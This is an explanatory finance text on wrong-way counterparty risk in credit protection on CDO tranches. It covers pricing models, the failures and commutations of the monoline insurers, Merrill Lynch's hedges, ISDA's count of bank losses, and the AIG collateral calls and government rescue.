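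Glasserman and Yang (2015), in *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in Measuring Counterparty Risk*, also find that the worst case can be too conservative. They start from a baseline model of how exposure and default are linked, and penalise departures from it. Reducing the penalty moves the CVA from near the baseline towards the worst case. This gives the bank a range of CVAs, though someone must still decide how much of it to take seriously.

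In *A free lunch and the credit crunch* (2008), written during the crisis, Jon Gregory argued that buyers of protection from monolines took on significant counterparty risk, more than the small amount that comes with any derivative, and that the cover had "little or no value" from a quantitative point of view. He considers the most senior tranche of an index of 125 investment-grade American companies, which loses money only after losses on the index pass 30 per cent. If creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar from each company that defaults, 63 of the 125 must default before the tranche loses anything. It is hard to imagine that a specialist guarantor of such tranches would still be financially sound by then.

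By the formula above, protection is worthless only if the seller is certain to fail and its creditors recover nothing. The first condition is nearly plausible for cover against losses this unlikely. The second is harder to meet, and banks later settled with some monolines for part of what they were owed. But the buyer also pays a fee, and cover worth 20 per cent as much as a safe seller's is a bad purchase at anything near the full price.

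### What the misstatement looks like by tranche

Turnbull had estimated the size of the error three years earlier, starting with its effect on trading profit. Suppose a trader buys five-year protection on $1 million of a company's debt and sells the same protection to someone else for 0.1 per cent a year more. If the trader ignores counterparty risk, the booked profit is $4,631. Turnbull assumed a correlation of 25 per cent between every pair of firms. If the company has a yearly default rate of 1 per cent and the firm that sold the trader protection has one of 0.5 per cent, the booked profit is overstated by $431, or 9 per cent. If the seller's default rate is 4 per cent, the overstatement rises to 41 per cent. Turnbull warned that ignoring the risk could give traders the wrong incentives. His warning also applies to the profits banks booked immediately on super-senior tranches paired with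 monoline cover.

He then examined a CDO based on the debt of 100 companies, $1 million each. One seller, with a yearly failure rate of 1 per cent, insured all three tranches. Calculating the overstatement exactly would have required a new simulation at every moment when the seller might fail, so he calculated upper and lower limits instead.

| Tranche | Overstatement at 5% correlation | Overstatement at 35% correlation |
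|---|---|---|
| First $5 million of losses | $14,000 to $21,000 | $19,000 to $21,000 |
| Next $5 million | $27,000 to $35,000 | $39,000 to $42,000 |
| Last $90 million | $9,000 to $12,000 | $145,000 to $153,000 |

The error on the senior tranche grows more than tenfold, while the errors on the other two change little by comparison. Part of that growth comes from a riskier tranche rather than from wrong-way risk. Turnbull raised the correlation among the borrowers along with their correlation with the seller, which made losses on the senior tranche more likely and so left more protection to lose. Even $153,000 is less than 0.2 per cent of the $90 million insured. But his seller was no more closely correlated with the companies in the pool than they were with one another. A monoline that had insured many similar pools would have been far more closely tied to each of them.

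### Which fails first

Brigo and Capponi found a case in which more correlation between the seller and the asset does not make protection worth less. They modelled a five-year CDS without collateral, bought by a very safe investor, and calculated the adjustment at different correlations between the seller and the company whose debt the CDS covered. The table gives their results in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

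| Correlation | Asset riskier than seller, steady credit spread | Asset riskier than seller, volatile credit spread | Seller riskier than asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.60 | 72.0 | 40.4 | 92.5 |
| 0.90 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 207.8 |
| 0.99 | 13.2 | 67.6 | 316.9 |

In the first column the adjustment climbs to about 70 and then collapses because of how the model produces defaults. Each company builds up default risk over time and fails when the total reaches a random threshold, and the correlation links the thresholds. At a correlation of 0.99, the two companies have almost the same threshold. If both thresholds are about 0.10, and risk builds up at 0.05 a year for the protected company and 0.02 a year for the seller, the company defaults after about two years and the seller after about five, so the seller can still pay when the company defaults. The riskier company nearly always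 defaults first, so the buyer has nearly always been paid by the time the seller fails.

If the protected company's credit spread is volatile, the company's risk may build up slowly and the seller may reach the threshold first, so the adjustment stays high. If the seller is riskier than the company, it nearly always fails first. The buyer then has to replace protection on a company that is very likely to fail too, and the adjustment rises to 316.9.

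The first column is reassuring only if the seller pays promptly. Turnbull tested a one-month delay between default and settlement, and the overstatement on his $1 million swap rose only from $431 to $451. Most monoline swaps, however, paid only as interest and principal fell due. A bank whose CDO defaulted in 2008 might have to wait many years for the last of its money, and the monoline had to stay solvent throughout, so it helped the bank little that the CDO had failed first.

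### Estimating the link

The correlation between the seller and the asset can determine most of a protection contract's value. Brigo and Capponi illustrated this with a hypothetical CDS in which Lehman Brothers bought protection on the oil company Shell from British Airways in January 2006. By May 2008 Shell's credit spread had widened, and the contract had gained 84.2 basis points before accounting for the risk that British Airways would fail. With that risk included, the gain in their low-volatility case was 78.1 basis points if Shell and British Airways were uncorrelated, 50.6 at a correlation of 0.5, and 12.3 at 0.8. They left how to estimate the correlation to further research. Even its direction is not obvious, since high oil prices hurt airlines and help oil companies, while a recession hurts both.

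Market prices are little help in measuring wrong-way risk. Kenyon and Green call the link between credit and exposure "largely opaque", because no traded credit instrument has a payout that varies with a bank's exposure to a counterparty. An ordinary CDS on the counterparty covers a fixed amount, so its price reflects the chance of default but not how much the counterparty will owe at the time. Prices of protection on baskets of companies do reflect correlation, but they became hard to interpret during the crisis. According to *Correlation breakdown, copula credit default models and arbitrage* (2009), some explanations of market prices in early 2008 required model correlations above 100 per cent, which is impossible.

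Historical correlations are not a much better guide. Kumar, Márkus and Hári (2021), in *Arbitrage-free pricing of CVA for cross-currency swap with wrong-way risk*, cite evidence that correlations change over time and report that the industry still had no standard way of modelling wrong-way risk. When they let the correlation vary randomly in their own model, the CVA differed substantially from the CVA under a high constant correlation.

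They also criticise the Gaussian copula, the most common tool for combining separate default probabilities into a joint one. Turnbull used it, as did Brigo and Capponi. Its pattern of dependence comes from the bell curve. With any constant correlation below 100 per cent, the modelled link between two events fades as both become more extreme, so the model is weakest for the rare joint disasters that super-senior protection was supposed to cover.

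The $50 million example shows how misleading an ordinary-looking correlation can be. The chance of loss is 2 per cent and the chance of seller failure is 1.5 per cent. In a Gaussian copula, a correlation of 25 per cent gives the seller about a 5 per cent chance of failing if the loss occurs, which would reduce the protection's value by about 4 per cent. A correlation of 45 per cent raises that chance to about 12 per cent and the reduction to about 9 per cent. Firms reported using these two correlations in the 2003 survey by ISDA, LIBA and IACPM. The correlation would have to be about 95 per cent to produce the 60 per cent chance of failure that cuts the value nearly in half. Few analysts would have proposed such a figure for a AAA monoline and a AAA tranche, though many might have agreed that a monoline with tens of billions of dollars of CDO cover would probably fail if super-senior tranches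 did.

The effect of a given correlation also depends on the model. Vrins compared several and found that correlation had a much stronger effect on exposure in a Gaussian copula than in models where the hazard rate varies randomly over time. A bank that estimated a correlation for one kind of model and used it in the other could badly misjudge its exposure, even if the estimate was good.

A buyer can avoid some of these difficulties by estimating P(seller fails | loss) directly. Suppose protection from a perfectly safe seller would cost $1 million and a monoline offers the same cover for $900,000. If buyers would recover 20 per cent of their claims from a failed monoline, the discount is large enough only if the monoline would fail in at most one in eight of the outcomes where the asset loses money, since 0.8 × 12.5 per cent is 10 per cent. The buyer then only has to judge whether the probability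 is above or below one in eight, by considering what else the monoline would owe in a mortgage market where a super-senior tranche defaults.

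## Monoline insurers: claims settled for part of their value

ACA was the first monoline to fail. It guaranteed its first structured security, one backed by a pool of other debts, in 2002, and within five years municipal bonds were only a small part of its business. By September 2007 it had guaranteed about $69 billion of structured deals, $22 billion of them backed by subprime mortgages, according to The Bond Buyer's *ACA Financial Enters Global Settlement* (2008). In all of 2007 it insured only $649 million of new municipal bonds.

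ACA had very little money behind these promises. ProgramBusiness' *Bond Insurer ACA Holds Off State Takeover* reports that ACA's share sale in November 2006 raised $89.4 million. That was 13 cents for every $100 it had guaranteed by the following September. It had other capital, but not enough. In the third quarter of 2007 it recorded a $1.7 billion loss on its structured contracts, about 2.5 per cent of the amount guaranteed, and that autumn it announced that its equity would be gone.

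Fitch cut ACA to BBB as early as 2004 because of concerns about its capital, strategy and risk management, and withdrew the rating when ACA's managers stopped supplying the information Fitch needed. Keith Buckley, a Fitch executive, told Congress this in February 2008 (Buckley (2008), in *The State of the Bond Insurance Industry*). Standard & Poor's kept ACA at A until 19 December 2007, when it cut the rating to CCC, a grade for companies close to default.

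The downgrade obliged ACA to post collateral that it did not have. That same day its customers waived their rights to collateral and to termination, according to the finance magazine CFO, so the rating trigger took effect as written but secured them no collateral. They extended the waivers five times while they negotiated, and in August 2008 all 29 customers gave up their protection on $65 billion of debt. In return they received $209 million in cash and nearly $1 billion of surplus notes, a form of insurer's debt, according to The Bond Buyer's *ACA Financial Guaranty Names New CEO Board of Directors*. ACA's notes paid no interest and ranked behind every other creditor, according to The Bond Buyer's *The Restructuring of ACA*.

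ACA kept its remaining assets for 726 policies, mostly on municipal bonds. Maryland's insurance commissioner, who regulated ACA and approved the deal, cared more about these customers than about the banks, and said that protecting the people who relied on those policies had always been an objective.

### How the AAA insurers lost their ratings

Money lasted longer at the larger monolines, which first lost the AAA ratings on which their business depended. Buckley described how this happened at Fitch, whose model set the capital an insurer needed according to the grades of the bonds it had guaranteed. When those bonds became riskier, the insurer needed more capital, even before it had paid any claims. On 5 November 2007 Fitch announced that it expected any insurer with a shortfall to raise capital or shed risk within four to six weeks.

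The insurers had guaranteed about $114 billion of CDOs with subprime exposure, in roughly 130 deals. All but one had been rated AAA without counting the guarantee. When Fitch rated the deals again that winter, 27 were still AAA and 49 were below investment grade. The table shows the position of the seven insurers that Fitch had rated AAA.

| Insurer | Debt guaranteed, June 2007 | Fitch's rating on 12 February 2008 |
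|---|---|---|
| MBIA | $731 billion | AAA, on watch for a downgrade |
| Ambac | $600 billion | AA, cut on 18 January |
| FSA | $506 billion | AAA, stable |
| FGIC | $349 billion | AA, cut on 30 January |
| XL Capital Assurance (through its parent, Security Capital Assurance) | $153 billion | A, cut on 24 January |
| Assured Guaranty | $146 billion | AAA, stable |
| CIFG | $87 billion | AAA, on watch for a downgrade |

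The five insurers in trouble had guaranteed the same kind of CDO. FSA and Assured had minimal exposure to them. Both also insured bonds, and FSA was bigger than most of the five, so neither size nor bond insurance itself explains the failures.

They also needed new capital at the same time. Fitch had given them AAA ratings partly because it assumed that such companies could always raise money in bad times. *Monolines in a world of pain*, an article on Risk.net, reports that MBIA raised $1 billion from the investment firm Warburg Pincus. But MBIA (2008) told Congress that it insured more than $1 trillion of debt, counting interest as well as principal, so the new money was less than 0.1 per cent of what it had guaranteed. XL's parent was still trying to raise $2.5 billion in July 2008, or 1.6 per cent of what it had guaranteed. It and Ambac had both postponed earlier attempts until markets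 improved, just before Fitch cut their ratings. The mortgage collapse that made the insurers need capital had also frightened off the investors who might have supplied it.

On 26 March 2008 Fitch cut FGIC to BBB and XL to BB. Standard & Poor's downgraded Ambac and MBIA in June, by which time CIFG had also lost its AAA rating. Protection on $100 of debt issued by Ambac's parent company then cost about $16.50 a year, according to *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit*. Moody's eventually estimated that FGIC's expected losses exceeded the resources it had for paying claims, Risk.net reported in *Moody's: FGIC unable to meet payments*.

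### Debts that grew without collateral

Most monolines posted no collateral, so whenever CDO prices fell, their bank customers received no cash and only recorded a larger amount due from the insurer. ISDA found that UBS's monoline cover had a market value of $11.5 billion in 2008, and that Royal Bank of Scotland's (RBS) peaked at $16.9 billion. Both amounts are before any deduction for the chance that the insurers would not pay.

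The absence of weekly cash payments also hid how weak the insurers were. A firm that has to make such payments runs short of cash early, while its debts are still fairly small. But a monoline could keep paying interest on a few defaulted bonds, as its policies required, even as the market value of its debts rose to several times its capital.

ISDA concluded that every financial intermediary of reasonable size should post collateral against price changes from the first day of a contract. But it doubted that this would have prevented the losses, because the banks already had the mortgage exposure and nobody would have taken the risk from a monoline once it had insured it. ISDA was right about cover already sold, since an insurer with capital of 2 or 3 per cent of the amount it insures cannot post collateral against a 50 per cent fall in value. A collateral requirement would probably have had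 more effect before the cover was sold. A monoline that expected to post cash collateral could not sensibly have sold tens of billions of dollars of cover, and banks would have found out sooner that no one could insure them.

### Merrill Lynch's hedges

Merrill Lynch began buying protection from the guarantors in July 2007, when it could not sell its own super-senior tranches. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised Merrill, worried about these hedges.

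At the end of 2007, Merrill Lynch held $30.4 billion of super-senior tranches. Its annual report for that year, *Form 10-K* (2008), subtracts $23.6 billion of hedges and gives a net exposure of $6.8 billion. The monolines had sold Merrill protection on $19.9 billion, and these contracts had gained $6.1 billion as the tranches fell in value.

Merrill deducted $2.6 billion from that gain because it did not expect to collect all of it. The deduction included the full $1.9 billion due from guarantors with junk ratings or no rating. The report does not name these guarantors, but they probably included ACA, which Standard & Poor's had downgraded nine days before the year ended. Merrill's managers told analysts on a call that they had reserved against their entire ACA exposure, according to notes in the blog post *Merrill* (Calculated Risk, 2008). Deductions on other hedges brought the charge for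 the year to $3.1 billion.

Merrill took only 16 per cent off what the better-rated guarantors owed it, though it had enough doubt about them to have bought $2 billion of protection from other firms against the failure of guarantors. Over the next six months, the deduction proved far too small. Merrill Lynch's *Form 10-Q* (2008), a quarterly report, gives the June figures in this table.

| Merrill's monoline cover on super-senior CDOs | December 2007 | June 2008 |
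|---|---|---|
| Notional amount | $19.9 billion | $18.7 billion |
| Market value if the monolines were sure to pay | $6.1 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Credit valuation adjustment | $2.6 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Value in Merrill's accounts | $3.5 billion | $2.9 billion |

Between December and June, the amount the monolines owed Merrill rose by $3 billion, but the value Merrill placed on that debt fell. Merrill's CDOs had continued to lose value, which increased its need for the cover but weakened the insurers so much that the cover was worth less.

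Merrill also had monoline cover on assets other than super-senior CDOs, such as corporate loans and commercial mortgages. This cover totalled $50.3 billion at the end of 2008, according to Merrill's *Form 10-K* for that year, and the guarantors owed $12.8 billion on it. Merrill deducted 60 per cent from what junk-rated guarantors owed, and 22 per cent even from what AAA guarantors owed.

### The dispute with XL

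XL Capital Assurance tried to cancel its contracts with Merrill. In 2007 it had sold Merrill seven CDSs covering $3.1 billion of CDOs. The contracts gave XL control rights, which let it direct how Merrill voted as a holder of the CDOs. Insurance Journal's *SCA Defends XL's Terminating Merrill Lynch Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains that such rights let a seller of protection liquidate a weakening pool before its losses grow.

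XL argued that Merrill had broken the contracts by promising the same rights to someone else, and it declared them void. Merrill sued on 19 March 2008 and accused XL of "sellers' remorse". XL had already reserved $417 million for losses on the seven contracts. Fitch said a ruling for XL could substantially help its capital and ratings, as Risk.net's *Monolines* reports. The failure of the CDOs had therefore given XL a strong reason to fight on a technicality.

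The other party was MBIA, which had sold Merrill similar swaps. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in New York found for Merrill on 10 June and published his reasons in July (Rakoff (2008), in *Merrill Lynch International v. XL Capital Assurance Inc*). He held that XL still had its voting rights, according to The Bond Buyer's *Federal Judge Releases Details of XL Capital Assurance, Merrill Lynch Swap Decision*. XL's contracts would end if Merrill failed to vote as XL instructed, whereas MBIA could choose whether to end its own contracts if Merrill didn't follow its instructions. Merrill could therefore vote as XL instructed and accept the risk that MBIA would end its contracts.

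Seven weeks after winning, Merrill agreed to give up all its CDO hedges with XL for $500 million, 20 per cent of the $2.5 billion they would have been worth had XL been certain to pay. Merrill had already written the hedges down by $1.5 billion, to about $1 billion, so it lost a further $529 million on the settlement.

A court ruling that XL owed the money could not ensure that XL was able to pay it. *Merrill raises yet more capital after Q2 losses* (2008) reports that Moody's was about to downgrade XL again if its parent failed to raise the $2.5 billion it was seeking. The settlement was part of a wider rescue. XL Capital, the insurance group from which the monoline took its name, paid $1.78 billion to end its own agreements with the monoline, and New York's insurance regulator supported the deal, according to InsureReinsure (2008). Merrill's $500 million probably depended on that payment.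 If Merrill had held out for the full amount, it might well have pushed the insurer into insolvency and waited years to receive less.

On the day it announced the settlement, Merrill also agreed to sell CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion to the private equity firm Lone Star for $6.7 billion. It lent Lone Star about three quarters of the price, and the loan was secured only on the CDOs, so Merrill would still bear the loss if their value fell much further. Monolines had insured $12.1 billion of the CDOs it sold. They owed Merrill $4.9 billion on that cover, but Merrill valued the claims at only $0.8 billion while it negotiated with MBIA and others to end them. By December its monoline cover on super-senior CDOs had fallen to $2.8 billion.

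In September 2008, most of Merrill's remaining super-senior hedges were with highly rated firms that were not monolines and had strong collateral agreements.

### What the insurers paid to cancel

A commutation is an agreement to cancel an insurance contract in return for a negotiated payment. Many banks accepted commutations once they saw that an insurer was unlikely to survive. In ISDA's example of the accounting, a bank holds $5 billion of insured CDOs whose value falls to $3 billion, so the insurance would be worth $2 billion if the insurer could pay in full. The bank expects to collect only a quarter of that, so it takes a CVA charge of $1.5 billion against its profits and carries the insurance at $500 million. If the insurer then pays $500 million to cancel the contract, the bank records neither a gain nor a loss. If the insurer pays more, the bank records a gain, even if it receives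 far less than the $2 billion it was owed.

The insurer makes its own estimate of the debt, reduced to allow for the chance that it will default. If it carries the debt at $700 million and pays $600 million to settle it, it records a gain of $100 million, and so does the bank. Neither gain measures how much of the original promise the insurer kept.

Ambac reported a gain of this kind in August 2008, when it paid $850 million to settle its guarantee on a $1.4 billion CDO built from tranches of other CDOs. It had already recorded about $1 billion of losses on the deal, so it expected to book a gain of roughly $150 million (Ambac, 2008). Its chief executive called the result favourable because widely circulated models had assumed a total loss (The Bond Buyer, *Ambac to Settle a CDO Exposure*). Three months later, Ambac paid $1 billion to end guarantees on four CDOs worth about $3.5 billion (PropertyCasualty360,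 *Ambac Commutes Four CDOs to $1B Cash*, 2008).

UBS cancelled claims with a market value of $6.6 billion in 2009. ISDA inferred from the bank's accounts that UBS received about $2 billion for them, because it had written off $4.6 billion of its credit valuation adjustment on those claims. The claims were as large as the notional amount of the cover, which means the insured CDOs had become almost worthless.

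| Insurer | Settlement | Debt covered | Payment | Cash per $100 of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 29 customers, August 2008 | $65 billion | $209 million, plus notes | $0.32 |
| XL | Merrill Lynch, July 2008 | $3.7 billion | $500 million | $14 |
| Ambac | Four CDOs, November 2008 | $3.5 billion | $1 billion | $29 |
| Several | UBS, during 2009 | $6.5 billion | about $2 billion | $31 |
| Ambac | One CDO, August 2008 | $1.4 billion | $850 million | $61 |

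These prices are not strictly comparable, because the insured debts had fallen by different amounts. Less than a third of ACA's cover was on subprime deals, for instance, so its customers' claims were much smaller than $65 billion. UBS recovered about 30 per cent of its claim and Merrill 20 per cent. Gregory had written that such cover had "little or no value". That was close to true for a bank that had counted on being paid in full, although the payments still came to billions of dollars.

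### ISDA's count of the losses

ISDA published the fullest estimate of the banks' losses on monolines in November 2011. An earlier ISDA paper had relied on a regulator's figure of only $2.7 billion for bad debts on derivatives at American banks from 2007 to early 2011. ISDA then realised that most of the subprime trades had been held by foreign banks and by firms that were not banks at the time, including Merrill. It therefore added up the CVA charges on monolines that 12 large banks had reported in their SEC filings for 2007 to 2010.

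The total was about $54 billion. Four groups accounted for $43 billion of it: Bank of America with Merrill Lynch, which it had bought, RBS, UBS and Citigroup. Merrill's share was $13.5 billion, or 34.6 per cent of its shareholders' equity at the end of 2006. UBS took charges of $7.8 billion, 19 per cent of its equity, and RBS took $12 billion, nearly 12 per cent. Adding up the banks one by one puts about $37 billion of the charges in 2008. (ISDA printed a higher total for that year because its yearly columns count Merrill and Bank of America twice. The four-year total is correct.)

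A CVA charge is an estimate rather than a realised loss. A bank that later recovers more than it expected reverses part of the charge, as UBS and Citigroup did in 2010. At the end of that year, the 12 banks still had nearly $18 billion of these adjustments on their books, which could have led to further losses or to recoveries.

The study also has limitations. ISDA chose the six foreign banks because of anecdotal evidence that they had lost heavily, so scaling the result up to all banks would be misleading. It recorded zero for Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan because neither published a figure, though both may have had losses. It assumed that every bank began 2007 with no adjustment, and it inferred Deutsche Bank's charges from year-end balances. Most filings did not separate cover on subprime CDOs from cover on other assets, so the $54 billion includes both. ISDA calls its figures "reasonable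 approximations", which seems fair because the total comes mostly from the banks' own disclosures.

### Was partial protection better than none?

ISDA argues that the banks would have lost more without the monolines, because the insurers absorbed part of the fall in the CDOs' value. In its $5 billion example, the insured bank ends up with $3.5 billion, while an uninsured bank with the same CDOs would have had $3 billion. UBS and Merrill did receive payments that they would not have had without the insurance. But ISDA doesn't estimate how much the cover saved the banks overall, and its example leaves out the fees they paid for it.

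It also assumes that the bank would have held the same CDOs with or without insurance. If the bank in the example had bought only $2 billion of CDOs because it could not insure them, it would have lost $800 million instead of $1.5 billion. Before fees, the insurance helped only if the bank would otherwise have held more than $3.75 billion. A smaller holding is plausible, because ISDA wrote in its history of the market that super-senior securities were "much easier to sell" with a strong firm's guarantee. Banks that could not have sold or insured these tranches might have made fewer of them.

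The argument is most convincing for the cover that Merrill bought from July 2007 onward. Merrill already held those tranches and could not sell them, so each dollar it recovered reduced a loss it would have suffered anyway. Even then, the hedges may have done some harm by making the problem look smaller. Merrill's managers and shareholders saw a net exposure of $6.8 billion at the end of 2007. If they had seen $30.4 billion, Merrill might have raised capital sooner or sold at better prices than Lone Star paid.

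ISDA is the derivatives industry's trade body, and it used the study to argue that ordinary derivatives had done banks little harm and that property lending was central to the crisis. The CVA figures do not depend on that argument, because they come from the banks' filings. ISDA was also critical of the dealers, whose management of this risk it called "highly flawed". The claim that banks were better off with the cover needs more caution, because it rests on a comparison that ISDA did not try to test.

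The cover did not transfer much of the risk, because its buyers and sellers all kept exposure to the same tranches. The FCIC named Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS among the firms with the greatest CDO losses, alongside guarantors such as Ambac and MBIA.

### What became of the insurers and the claims

By late 2011 most of the monolines had gone out of business, according to ISDA, and only one company was still writing new insurance in any quantity. A few others were in run-off, meaning they sold no new policies and paid claims on old ones as they fell due. One of these was ACA, which its former customers controlled. XL Capital Assurance had changed its name to Syncora.

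Some of the cover fared better and was still in place after the crisis. UBS had bought cover on corporate and other debts as well as on subprime CDOs, and far fewer of the non-subprime debts failed. At the end of 2010 it still had $11.9 billion of cover on them, having cancelled very little. Bank of America, including Merrill, still had $38.4 billion of monoline cover. The insurers owed it $9.4 billion on that cover at market prices, of which it expected to lose $5.3 billion.

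Ambac, like ACA, replaced other claims with surplus notes, a different kind of debt. In 2025, investors who held these notes were still asking to take part in proceedings before Wisconsin's insurance regulator, and some described themselves as former policyholders. Ambac (2025) replied that holding the notes gave them no right to take part as policyholders.

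## AIG: protection that paid because the government stepped in

Merrill Lynch and UBS gave up their monoline cover in return for 20 to 30 per cent of what the insurers owed them. AIG had sold protection on the same kind of CDO, and by September 2008 it was running out of cash too. Yet 16 of its customers received the full face value of the securities it had insured. AIG had posted billions of dollars in collateral as prices fell, and then the Federal Reserve lent it the money to post more.

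### What AIG had insured

McDonald and Paulson divide the $527 billion of debt that AIG protected at the end of 2007 into four groups.

| Debt protected | Notional amount |
|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion |
| Prime residential mortgages | $149 billion |
| Corporate debt and pools of corporate loans | $70 billion |
| Multi-sector CDOs | $78 billion |

AIG had protected $379 billion of corporate loans and prime mortgages so that banks could hold less capital. In 2008 it lost only 0.1 per cent of that amount, measured at market prices.

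A multi-sector CDO mixes residential mortgage bonds, commercial mortgage bonds and other debts in one pool. These CDOs made up 15 per cent of the book but caused 98 per cent of the $11.5 billion that AIG lost on CDSs in 2007. One was Adirondack 2005-1, a $1.5 billion CDO that Goldman Sachs created. Residential mortgage bonds were to make up 79 per cent of its pool, and AIG protected the two most senior tranches, worth $1.3 billion.

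Few people outside the unit knew much about this business. AIG's annual report for 2006 gave the total amount of its CDSs but not what they covered, and AIG first told investors about the multi-sector cover in August 2007. *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* (Peirce, 2014) reports that executives at the parent company did not know AIG would have to post collateral if the insured securities lost value. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal regulator with the broadest authority over AIG, looked at the CDSs in July 2007 and concluded that the risk was too small to measure. Goldman Sachs sent its first demand for collateral a week later, according to *September 2008*, the inquiry commission's chapter on the rescue (FCIC, 2011).

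### One collateral call, worked through

AIG had agreed different thresholds with different customers. Suppose it has protected $100 million of the same CDO for each of three banks, and the CDO's price falls by 15 per cent. The thresholds in this table are the real ones from December 2007, which McDonald and Paulson took from an AIG document.

| Buyer | Threshold | First call | Further call if the threshold drops to zero |
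|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Scotland | 0% | $15 million | none |
| Goldman Sachs | 4% | $11 million | $4 million |
| Merrill Lynch | 8% | $7 million | $8 million |

AIG owes each bank $15 million at market prices, but Merrill can demand only $7 million of it until a downgrade removes the threshold.

Goldman's 4 per cent threshold applied only while AIG's unit was rated in the AA range. Merrill's threshold also depended on the rating of the insured CDO, and shrank on a sliding scale as either rating fell. Société Générale, which had the most cover of any bank in the document at $18.6 billion, had the same terms as Merrill. Some other contracts required no collateral.

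The example assumes that both sides agree on the price, but they often disagreed because the CDOs rarely traded. If Goldman thought the CDO had fallen by 15 per cent and AIG thought it had fallen by 8, Goldman would demand $11 million and AIG would offer $4 million. In testimony to the commission, Goldman Sachs (2010) complained that AIG had refused to provide its own valuations for almost six months. Goldman had a reason to push for more collateral, since it had sold matching protection to clients and had to post collateral to them.

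### The calls of September 2008

McDonald and Paulson give the total calls on AIG's multi-sector cover as its cash ran out.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral called | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
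| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

On Monday 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three rating agencies downgraded AIG. Standard & Poor's cut it three notches to A−. The collateral calls rose by $8.6 billion between Friday and Monday, and Société Générale accounted for more than $5.5 billion of the increase.

The thresholds explain only part of this. Eight per cent of Société Générale's $18.6 billion is about $1.5 billion, so if its cover was still about that size, new valuations or other contract terms must have produced most of its increase. A buyer could not have used its own threshold to predict how much AIG would have to raise on the day of a downgrade.

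AIG had about $1 trillion of assets but only about $9 billion in cash to meet these demands. Most of its liquid assets belonged to its insurance companies, and regulators restricted how much those companies could send to the parent. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, called the spiral of collateral calls and weakening credit a "vicious cycle" in testimony to Congress (Baxter, 2010, in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties*).

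### Securities lending

Like the CDSs, AIG's bond lending drained its cash. Its life insurers owned large amounts of corporate bonds, which an AIG company lent to banks, nearly always for a month at a time. The banks handed over cash as security, and AIG invested it until they returned the bonds. Lenders normally keep such cash in investments they can sell quickly. At the end of 2007 AIG had 65 per cent of it in mortgage securities, CDOs and similar assets, compared with an average of 33 per cent in an industry survey.

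Suppose a bank borrows a bond from AIG and leaves $100 in cash as collateral. If AIG spends the cash on mortgage securities that fall to $70, it is $30 short when the bank wants its money back. AIG can hide the shortfall as long as another bank takes the first one's place. Its securities-lending programme reached $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007, and AIG needed most of the borrowers to stay.

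The borrowers began to leave in 2008, and AIG offered them better terms to prevent a run. It paid them more for the use of their cash and accepted less cash than the bonds were worth, and the parent company made up the difference. In August an employee of the New York Fed noted that Credit Suisse did not need the bonds it was borrowing and that AIG was using the deals to raise cash. On 15 September, AIG had to pay $5.2 billion to borrowers who returned bonds. Together with new collateral calls on its CDS, that came to $13.8 billion, more than all the cash AIG had held the previous Friday.

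The lending programme lost at least $21 billion in 2008, compared with $28.6 billion on AIG's CDSs. Peirce calls the programme an equally big part of AIG's collapse. McDonald and Paulson calculate that eight of AIG's eleven largest American life insurers in the programme would have ended 2008 with negative capital without the government rescue. Eric Dinallo, then New York's insurance superintendent, disagreed, telling Congress that the life companies would have been solvent by about $10 billion without federal help.

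The lending programme made the wrong-way risk much worse for a bank that had bought protection from AIG, because AIG had invested in mortgage securities as well as insuring them. The two businesses also damaged each other directly. Dinallo testified that the disputes over CDS collateral made it harder to wind down the lending programme in an orderly way and hastened demands from the banks that had borrowed bonds.

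### The rescue

AIG first looked for private money. The New York Fed asked JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs to assemble a group of banks to lend AIG $75 billion, but the effort collapsed after Lehman failed. Baxter told the commission that every bank decided "we've got to protect our own balance sheet". Like the monolines, AIG needed capital just when potential investors most wanted to keep their own.

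On 16 September the New York Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Neil Barofsky, the inspector general for the bank rescue programme, told Congress that the Fed had prepared no plan of its own and largely copied the terms of the failed private loan. These included an effective interest rate above 11 per cent and a stake of about 80 per cent in the company (Barofsky (2010), in *Statement of Neil Barofsky*). The loan was so expensive to service that it made further downgrades more likely. Public support for AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion.

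The loan stopped AIG from defaulting, but it left the CDSs in place, and their buyers could keep calling for collateral. By 6 November AIG had drawn $61 billion of the loan. It was due to announce a third-quarter loss of about $25 billion on 10 November, and the rating agencies had warned that they would downgrade it again unless it had a solution to its cash shortage.

The New York Fed considered guaranteeing AIG's contracts in exchange for an end to collateral calls, but it lacked the legal authority. It also considered asking the banks to help finance a company that would buy the CDOs, but that would have taken too long to negotiate. Instead, it lent $24.3 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane III, and AIG put in $5 billion to absorb the first losses. Maiden Lane III bought the insured CDOs from 16 banks, and the banks cancelled their CDSs.

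The CDOs had a face value of about $62 billion. The banks sold them at market value, for about $27 billion, and kept the $35 billion of collateral AIG had already posted. For each $100 of face value, a bank received about $44 from the sale and kept about $56 in collateral.

### Why the banks gave no discount

The New York Fed called eight of the largest buyers over two days to ask for a discount. UBS offered 2 per cent if the other seven did the same, but they refused.

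Baxter argued that the Fed had nothing to bargain with. It had already shown that it would not let AIG fail, and the banks would not have suffered much if AIG had failed, because their collateral and the market value of their CDOs already added up to par in most cases. Barofsky thought the Fed had given up too easily. It had decided to treat every bank alike, which gave each large bank a veto, and it refused to use its influence as a regulator. He noted that officials had used that influence weeks earlier to persuade nine large institutions to accept $125 billion of public investment.

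Baxter's account of the banks' position in November is accurate, but it omits where much of their collateral came from. According to McDonald and Paulson's figures, AIG had posted $18.5 billion on these CDOs before the rescue and posted the other $16.5 billion afterwards, with the help of the Fed's loan. The banks could refuse a discount in November partly because public money had strengthened their position since September.

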